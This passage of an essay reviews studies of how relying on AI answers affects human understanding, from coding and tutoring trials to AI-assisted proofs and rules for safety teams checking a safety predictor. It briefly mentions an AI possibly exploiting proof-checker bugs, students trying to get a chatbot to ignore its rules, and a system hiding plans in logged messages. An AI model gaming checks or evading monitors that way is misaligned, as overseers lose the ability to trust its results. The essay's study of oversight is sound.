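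Doctors who train with AI from the beginning may even benefit. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later, independent work of six Polish doctors and reported better results for those who had trained with AI. The sample was so small that those doctors may just have been more able. Still, a trainee could plausibly learn from an aid that points to a growth they have overlooked, because they can then look at the growth and remember its appearance.

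A safety team would rarely get this kind of lesson, because its members can't tell by looking at a design that the predictor was right. The endoscopists also kept using their hands and eyes throughout every examination, with or without AI, but a researcher who asks for a conclusion and then reads the explanation may get no practice at reaching conclusions.

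## Programmers who asked questions and programmers who delegated

The experienced endoscopists already had the skill that AI might have eroded, whereas a safety team studying a new kind of design would have to build much of its understanding while already using the predictor. The plan assumes that people who only get answers and have to put them together themselves will understand the result better than people who receive finished work. We can test this assumption by comparing programmers who ask chatbots questions with programmers who have agents write the code.

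### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic with 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week. Participants worked on two tasks using Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer while other functions run. Participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to finish as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web, and half could also use an AI chatbot. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors in code, work out what code does and explain the ideas behind Trio.

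The chatbot could see a participant's code, but participants had to paste or type its suggestions into their own files. Like a non-agentic predictor, it only answered questions. It gave the complete solution to anyone who asked for it.

The people with the chatbot averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 65% for the people without it. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01), so the average person without the chatbot did better than roughly three quarters of those with it. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, but the gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance.

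The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing the errors.

An AI that only answers questions can therefore leave people understanding less than if they had worked without it. The trial had no group that used an agent, so it can't show whether an agent would have reduced understanding more, though Shen and Tamkin expect it would.

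### Six ways of using the same chatbot

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people with AI into six groups by how they used the chatbot. The last row shows the people without AI for comparison.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
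| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| No AI | 26 | about 25 | about 65% |

The seven people who asked the chatbot only about concepts wrote their own code, ran into many errors and fixed them without help. They did about as well on the quiz as people without AI, so the chatbot's answers don't seem to have added to what they learned. But the people who had the chatbot write everything finished only two and a half minutes sooner, and they scored 26 points lower than those who asked about concepts.

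Programmers in the lowest-scoring group asked many questions, between 5 and 15 each. They wanted the chatbot to solve a problem or confirm that their code was right. One programmer in the trial asked whether the code looked right and suggested moving on to the next function if it did. This is much like asking a predictor whether a design is safe.

Participants chose their own style, so the comparison between styles is not randomised. Someone who already understood the ideas behind Trio would find it easier to ask good conceptual questions and would also do better on the quiz, while someone who was lost might keep pasting in error messages. The groups are also very small. Anthropic's summary says the trial does not establish a causal link between style and learning.

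A larger experiment shows how much this kind of choice can matter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people practised fraction problems with or without an AI, then attempted three more without it. In the second of the paper's three experiments, with 585 people in the analysis, those assigned the AI solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%. Within the AI group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and people who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%.

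The 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers is weaker evidence for hints than it looks. In the AI group, 37 people said they had not used the AI at all, and they solved 89%. They had practised in much the same way as the people who were never offered an AI, yet they did 12 points better, probably because they were more able or more motivated to begin with. A difference of that size could account for the whole gap. A short test at the start found no significant differences between the groups, but it had only three easy problems.

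### When researchers chose the form of help

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the plan's assumption in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students one of two AI systems to help them build a web-based variant of noughts and crosses. One was an agent that edited the students' code. The other was a chatbot that could not see their code and was meant to give only syntax help and generic snippets of up to five lines. The students then answered questions about their own programs.

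| Type of question | Agent | Restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent snippets is in your program? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code were different? | 74% | 75% |

The students who had used the agent could barely recognise their own code, scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing on the first type of question. They also knew less about what the code was for. But they were just as good at predicting the effect of a change, which is an essential part of understanding code. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that the agent's users still understood how the website behaved. The students could see the relevant code, so anyone who knew web design could have worked out, for example, that deleting the rule that centres the page would move everything to the left.

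Both groups then added features to their games with help only from the restricted chatbot, and did about equally well. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that the agent's users gained from starting with better code and lost about as much from understanding it less. This supports delegation to some extent, at least when the next task is a small addition to a working program.

The chatbot differed from the agent in that it could not edit the students' files and refused to do most of the work. The refusal may well have mattered more, because Shen and Tamkin's chatbot could not edit files either, yet its users learned less than people without AI. Like cyborgism, the restricted chatbot was designed to leave much of the thinking to people. A predictor with the same restriction would lose much of its value, and users may resist it. Five of Balepur's students tried to persuade the chatbot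 to ignore its rules, and students in both groups generally preferred the agent.

People can still learn a good deal with an unrestricted chatbot. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one short piece of code alone and another with a chatbot. The participants then searched for errors the researchers had planted in both pieces and in a third, for which they had read only the task description. They found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written alone, 80% in the code they had produced with the chatbot and 67% in the code they had never seen.

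This supports the plan, because reviewers who receive finished work are like people reading code they haven't seen before. The participants understood code much better when they had asked for it and fitted it together. They still missed more errors in it than in code they had written alone, perhaps partly because they had spent only about 15 minutes producing it, compared with 25 minutes when working alone.

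What people do with an answer also matters. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) randomly assigned 78 novices to build a web application without AI, with unrestricted AI, or with an AI whose code they could use only after explaining how it worked. The researcher then took the AI away, planted an error in each person's application and gave them 30 minutes to repair it. Of those who had worked without AI, 69% repaired the error, compared with 23% of those with unrestricted AI and 62% of those who had to explain the code.

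Both AI groups used the same code-writing model, and their applications worked about equally well before the researcher planted the error. However, people who had to explain the code spent about 16 minutes longer building their applications, and Sankaranarayanan accepts that the slower pace alone may have helped. The six people with unrestricted AI who repaired the code had asked for an average of 4.2 explanations each, compared with 0.4 for those who failed, but they chose how many to ask for.

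To compare answers with hints in teaching, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about a thousand high-school mathematics students to practise with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints, or without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, compared with the group that practised without AI, students with ordinary GPT-4 scored 48% higher during practice but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. The hint version largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than the group without AI, according to *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026).

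According to the news site PsyPost, the researchers gave only the hint version the correct solutions, so that it would not make things up. Some of that version's advantage may therefore have come from making fewer mistakes.

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested their own hint-giving tutor on more than 6,000 younger pupils. With the tutor, pupils needed fewer attempts to recover from mistakes but took longer to do so. Some pupils had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Among these, pupils with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher than those without it when tested a week later on the first topic they had practised, though the evidence for this gain is borderline.

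An AI that gives full answers can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI while undergraduates studied a new topic and wrote an essay about it. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests, and the gain was still there a week later. Nobody could use AI during the tests, according to a later version of the paper. Part of the benefit came from students letting the AI do some of the writing and spending more time looking for information about the topic, which was what they were tested on.

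### Questions that feed reasoning and questions that replace it

People can ask for information to reason with, or for the conclusion they were supposed to reach themselves. A programmer who asks "why does this fail?" can use the answer to fix the program and avoid the same mistake elsewhere. A safety team that asks "is this design safe?" and receives a probability of 0.98 has its conclusion without having to reason about the design.

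An answer supports a person's reasoning if they must still take another step that they could get wrong, and replaces that reasoning if they only have to accept the answer. This is a better test than the question's wording, which doesn't show the difference on its own. If a programmer's task is to find out why a program fails, for example, then "why does this fail?" asks for the conclusion.

Suppose the team asks about three versions of its design, and the predictor gives the original a 0.98 probability of staying safe, a version with less monitoring 0.97 and a version with a longer memory 0.75. The team then has to work out why the longer memory matters. It might guess that the system uses its memory to pursue plans over many days, and so expect a version whose memory is wiped every night to be nearly as safe as the original. If the predictor gives that version 0.76, the guess was probably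 wrong and the team has to think again. If the team had instead asked for the main danger in the longer memory and the best way to remove it, it might have received a correct answer in a minute and had nothing left to work out.

A non-agentic predictor can answer all of these questions, so its lack of agency does not determine which ones people ask. The plan depends on people choosing questions that leave some of the reasoning to them, even when asking for the conclusion would be faster and more reliable.

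Many people delegate to the AI instead of asking it questions. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of those with the AI said they mainly used it to get answers, and 27% said they mainly asked for hints or clarifications. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their trial on a different recruitment site, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. These were paid online participants, who had less reason than safety researchers to care about the subject.

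The team has to ask at some point whether the design is safe, because it must decide whether to build it. Asking does no harm if the team has also worked through the narrower questions. But if the team asks nothing else, it has left nearly all of the work to the predictor, even though the predictor isn't an agent. A programmer who gets code from a chatbot still has to put it into a program and run it, but a safety assessment is finished once it has a conclusion.

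Programmers also find out quickly when they have misunderstood something, because their code fails. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the people who asked the chatbot only about concepts learned Trio partly by fixing these failures. A safety team rarely gets such feedback, so it may learn less than the programmers did, even if it asks equally good questions.

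## Mathematicians with proofs they did not find

Mathematicians can get feedback as clear as a programmer's, but they may learn much less from it. AI has recently produced mathematical results that a computer can check completely, so people can be certain of an answer before anyone understands it. These results came from general AI models working with people, so they are not evidence about whether a non-agentic predictor would be safe or accurate. They are relevant to comprehension, though, because mathematicians are now trying to understand the answers after the fact.

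### What the Riemann certificate establishes

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2. The function is closely tied to how prime numbers thin out as they get larger. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

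A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted the wording. Loeffler and Stoll had described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could suspect Alpöge or Claude of adjusting the statement to suit the proof.

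The communities also ran the proof through several separately written checkers, in case one had a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He had never seen an AI try this unprompted, but he still wrote a checker that comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption.

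None of these checks required anyone to understand the argument, but they weren't rubber-stamping, because any of them could have failed. Nobody had to trust whoever produced the proof, just as you can check a completed sudoku without trusting whoever filled it in. The safety team, however, has to trust the predictor's 0.98.

A reader can't learn from the certificate why the hypothesis is true. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge is in a similar position. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. He warned in a footnote that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". So he can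 be sure of the conclusion, but he doesn't yet fully comprehend it because he can't fully explain why it holds.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Reading the original code at one line a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would take about 140 years. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which would take about eight months at the same pace. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version proves the same five theorems and passed all his checks. Sernau's group also posted a "readable" edition, which is four times as long as the compact one. A shorter proof takes less time to read, but it may omit what a reader needs to follow it.

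Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide for human readers with help from three AI systems. The second draft runs to 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes, and from two other estimates that it proves using published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. Someone who studies the guide can understand how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the inequality, and will know that they are still relying on the Lean code for the inequality itself.

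Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expects that mathematicians could produce a readable proof of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. He told WIRED that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. The same article explains that a widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages was Alpöge's joke. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and that he said no human yet fully understands it.

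Others were angrier. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford, who called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it, and Andrew Granville, who thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first. Their complaint seems harsh, since the code let other people start work on such an account at once, but it shows how unusual it is for a mathematician to announce a proof he can't explain.

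Mathematicians understood an earlier AI proof much sooner. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full one. On 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had already made sense of the proof. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says it combined many things that people had already toyed with. This likely explains the speed, because the experts had the background to follow the proof, as the people in Grimm's meeting had when they heard "traffic". Keating's first impression was that the full Riemann proof was very different.

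### How Tao digested a counterexample

The best record of someone building an explanation after the fact concerns a smaller result. A polynomial map takes several numbers as inputs and returns the same number of outputs, each a polynomial in the inputs. Its Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two neighbouring inputs to the same output. The Jacobian conjecture was that such a map never sends any two different inputs to the same output, so that another polynomial map can always undo it.

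In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable:

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),
*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the last coordinate of the output at the second point is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified the map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement.

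The check is quick but doesn't show why such a map should exist. The mathematician Terence Tao explained the difficulty in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. For a map like this one, the determinant could have had about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel. The map's three polynomials have at most 120 coefficients each to adjust, so the cancellation looks like a miracle.

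Other people had already explained the example geometrically, and Tao tried to retell their explanation with as few miracles as possible. He first split the problem into three requirements that he could work on separately. The map must never send neighbouring inputs to the same output, it must sometimes send distant inputs to the same output, and its inputs must form an ordinary three-dimensional space, perhaps after a polynomial change of coordinates.

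He then built the map using school algebra. Its input is a linear polynomial and a quadratic one, and its output is their product, a cubic. The cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) can come from three different inputs, because any of its three factors could have been the linear one. This is why the counterexample sends three points to the same point.

Neighbouring inputs have different products. Suppose the linear factor has the root 1 and the quadratic has the roots 2 and 3. If both factors change slightly and the product now has the roots 1.01, 1.99 and 3.02, then 1.01 clearly belongs to the linear factor. This would fail only if the two factors shared a root. Tao prevents that by requiring their resultant to equal 1, since the resultant is zero exactly when the factors share a root. The same condition rules out doubling one factor and halving the other, which would give the same product.

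The two factors have five coefficients in total. The resultant condition reduces the space of inputs to four dimensions, and Tao cuts it to three by fixing one combination of the cubic's coefficients. Only one of the essentially three kinds of cut leaves an ordinary three-dimensional space. With that cut, the awkward part of the space reduces to two equations, *bc* = 1 and *b*²*c* = 1. Dividing the second by the first gives *b* = 1, so *c* = 1. A general theorem allows up to six solutions, and the argument works because there is only one. Tao writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this, so he verifies it by calculation. Finally, he writes everything out in coordinates and recovers the original formula, apart from trivial changes of variable.

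A reader who has followed this explanation can work out what would happen if the case were changed, as Hills requires. If the two factors could share a root, neighbouring inputs could give the same output. If the product were a quartic with four different roots, there would be four ways to choose the linear factor instead of three. But the reader could not have predicted which cut would work, because at that point the explanation becomes a calculation. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different approach and explains which terms appear in the formula, but not their coefficients.

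Tao had to do much more than read an explanation trace. He reorganised the problem, replaced unfamiliar tools with ones he knew, and looked for anything that still seemed like luck. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations, so asking an AI questions can be part of building an explanation.

### Whether a result needs to be understood

In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston argued that the purpose of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four-colour theorem with a huge computer calculation, and Thurston thought the controversy over their proof had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. People also wanted to understand the proof. Fast answers can also leave a subject with fewer people who understand it. Thurston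 wrote that his own rapid early results in the theory of foliations had helped to empty the field, because mathematicians advised one another to stay away while he was cleaning it out.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something shareable and intelligible that gives people insight. By this definition, Alpöge has not yet produced one. Tao, in his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), keeps the ordinary meaning of proof but argues that mathematicians still have to absorb a correct and readable proof. They do this by restating the result in its natural generality, finding "its right proof rather than its first proof" and connecting it to neighbouring results. Tao calls this the slowest stage and the one that AI tools are least able to speed up. He also points out that AI's success in mathematics depends on theories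 that people have reworked in this way for centuries.

The opposing view is that a correct result is useful whether or not anyone understands its proof. Mathematicians have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that a correct proof confirms all of them immediately. Someone who uses one of these results needs to know exactly what the hypothesis states, but can ignore the 17 million lines. This strong argument makes "empty triumph" an exaggeration.

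But the certificate covers only the theorems as stated, so a mathematician who wants to prove a similar hypothesis for another family of functions needs the ideas behind the proof. Hector Pasten, quoted in the same article, expects a proof that is both correct and understood to complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out, so much of what they hoped to gain was the explanation. A safety team, by contrast, doesn't know whether its design is safe, so a reliable yes or no would be very valuable even without reasons.

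### What a safety claim lacks

The team can't get that yes or no from a proof checker. The team's question is about how a system will behave in the world, and the predictor answers with a probability. Even if someone proved a theorem about the design, people would still have to decide whether the theorem captured what they cared about.

Even in mathematics, it is hard to check that a formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog Xena, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version looks right, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also reports that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its recent theorems, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't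 state the paper's main result. The formal statement of another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions.

A checker would expose the mistake about Fermat, because nobody can prove a false statement, but it wouldn't catch a statement that is true but too weak. If the team defines "working covertly" as sending messages that don't appear in the logs, a checker would accept a valid proof that the system never works covertly, even though the system could hide its plans inside messages that do appear there. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis avoids this problem because mathematicians have agreed for 167 years on what the hypothesis means, whereas safety researchers have no comparable agreement about what "safe" means.

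Tao knew the counterexample was correct before he tried to explain it, and he knew he had explained it when his construction led back to the original formula. A team that tries to work out for itself why the predictor's answer is right, and a design is safe, has neither advantage. Even if its explanation were as clear as Tao's, the team could find it just as satisfying if the design were dangerous.

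## Procedures meant to keep people reasoning

A safety team's feeling of understanding doesn't reliably show that it is still reasoning, so the team needs procedures that would expose a mistake. Suppose the laboratory tries to keep people alert by changing how the team works, one rule at a time, rather than by using a weaker predictor or displaying more cautious numbers.

### Answering before the predictor

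First, each member has to record a probability that the design is safe, with a reason, before seeing the predictor's answer. Someone who wrote 0.80 has had to look at the design, and has a difference to explain if the predictor gives 0.98. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, where a rule interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think before deciding. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

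Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of forcing with 199 online participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and explained why, but it picked the wrong one a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

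| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. The results combine three kinds of forcing, which did not differ significantly, so they don't show the effect of answering first on its own.

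Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy overall. Judging from the averages, it raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. With a predictor that is wrong 2% of the time, effects of that size would make the team less accurate overall. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if missing an error were at least 13 times as bad as rejecting a right answer. In the worked example it was 19 times as bad, so the laboratory might still want the rule.

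Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use them again, though these two differences could be due to chance. However, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. If a laboratory lets its staff choose the interface they prefer, they may choose the one that protects them least from accepting the AI's errors.

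A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists forcing among the methods with positive effects, but several later experiments are less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy in stages from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer. In the last stage, these participants were right 52% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. Only six of the 48 reported noticing the decline without prompting.

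The participants who answered first kept their skill, since their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout. But they became less confident in those answers and abandoned correct ones. The researchers suspect that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias, this time when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 employees wrote answers to questions about company policy with AI suggestions that were sometimes made up. Forcing did not offset the harm from the made-up suggestions. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's contradictory one to it. People who usually had to write first may also have used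 the AI more on tasks without that rule (*p* = 0.09).

Answering first is still worthwhile because it leaves a record. Schlicker and colleagues needed people's first answers to tell that they were deferring to the AI. The laboratory could also ask for a written reason whenever someone changes an answer from 0.80 to 0.98. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that radiology residents who changed only their confidence after seeing an AI's output did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. If a team often gave this reason, it would know it was deferring.

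### Explanations that are easy to check

A member who has to justify moving to 0.98 needs to know what that number is based on, so the laboratory has the predictor explain every answer. The explanation could expose a mistake or make a wrong answer more convincing.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people check an explanation if checking takes much less effort than solving the problem themselves. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants saw the AI's route highlighted, and this route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

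The highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in smaller ones, which people could solve more easily alone. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", helped no more than giving no explanation, because people had to trace the route themselves. In one small group of 15 people, who saw the route turn blue after it crossed a wall, no one accepted a wrong answer. People also relied less on wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

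Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which explanations, even ones written by people, made participants accept more of an AI's answers, both right and wrong. In those studies, checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, which may account for the difference. Buçinca and colleagues' figures can't show how explanations affect acceptance, since nobody in their experiment saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation.

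Other kinds of explanation have mixed results too. Ziadeh and Knoche describe studies in which explanations included evidence against the AI's recommendation. Some found that people spent longer considering the recommendation, while others found only that the task took more mental effort. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when those answers listed sources.

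An explanation is most useful to the team if a mistake in it would be easy to see. If the 0.98 depends on the system being unable to alter its own training, an engineer might be able to check that in an hour by inspecting the system's permissions. If it depends on the system having no hidden goals from training, checking that is about as hard as answering the original question, and the team will be tempted to take it on trust. A predictor's mistaken explanation may have no obvious fault, unlike the wrong routes in the mazes, which all crossed a visible wall.

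### Planted errors

Reviewers may stop looking for faults in explanations if they rarely find any. The laboratory therefore mixes some answers it knows are wrong into the predictor's output. This measures how well people are checking and gives them faults to find.

Every day, X-ray machines at many airports add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of real bags, then show screeners whether they caught the threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these planted threats. Under EU rules, screeners whose catch rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

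Some evidence suggests that planting targets also helps people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, only one in ten of which contained a T. For half of the students, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. Simpler remedies, such as making people wait before they answer, had failed in earlier research.

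However, when students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly at finding the letter the researchers planted more often. A team given planted arithmetic mistakes may likewise get better at finding arithmetic mistakes but still miss a false assumption about how training works.

Planted errors also have to be realistic. The screeners in Riz à Porta and colleagues' study judged that 34% of the planted images had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners can learn to recognise these images without getting better at finding real weapons.

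*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment that is a good model for a laboratory. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A laboratory that planted errors only in a predictor's first few answers, before people trusted it, could miss an effect like this.

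The planted errors should include false reassurance as well as false alarms. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI models false notes about code they were checking for security flaws. Notes claiming that a missing safeguard was present reduced the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked for the supposedly missing safeguard and found it. People may behave differently, but they too have more reason to investigate an alarm than good news.

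Planting errors could also damage trust in the predictor. Suppose the team receives 100 answers a month, two of them wrong, and the laboratory adds eight planted errors. Someone who can't tell the planted errors from the real ones will conclude that the predictor is wrong 9% of the time instead of 2%. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that planting works because people come to expect more targets, so it may work partly by reducing trust.

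The laboratory can limit the harm from planted errors by telling the team how many to expect and revealing each one before anyone acts on it. But a reviewer who knows that four in five errors are planted may assume that a real error is planted too.

### Questions the team may not ask

A team can catch planted errors and still leave the original thinking to the predictor. The laboratory therefore lets the team ask the predictor about mechanisms, test results and possible experiments, but not whether the design is safe.

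In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and decide whether to send medical help or the police. Some received advice from an AI that the researchers had biased to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men. When this AI recommended the police, the odds that clinicians would call them nearly tripled. When it only flagged a risk of violence, it had no clear effect on clinicians' decisions, which remained unbiased.

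The flags also had less influence when the AI was unbiased. They multiplied the odds that clinicians would call the police by about 1.6, while recommendations multiplied them by 2.7. Similarly, a safety team that never saw the predictor's verdicts couldn't be misled by the bad ones, but it would also lose the benefit of the good ones, and a very capable predictor's verdicts would usually be good.

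*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) proposes building decision aids around people's own hypotheses instead of the machine's recommendation. It argues that existing forms of cognitive forcing don't go far enough, because they still explain only the machine's decision. Under its approach, the team might hypothesize that a longer memory lets the system plan over many days, then ask the predictor for evidence for and against that hypothesis. The paper argues for this approach but does not test it.

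The team could easily get around the restriction by asking for the probability that none of ten listed failures will happen, which is effectively the verdict. A better rule might be for someone outside the team to obtain the verdict and keep it sealed until the team has decided. If the verdict differed from the team's decision, the team would have to find out why before building anything. This keeps the predictor's best evidence but still makes the team reach its own conclusion.

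### Defending the conclusion without the predictor

The team could reach that conclusion by combining answers it does not understand. The laboratory's final rule is that a member picked at random must defend the conclusion without the predictor. Colleagues ask how the conclusion would change if the design were slightly different. On Hills's account, someone who has only memorised the explanation will struggle to answer.

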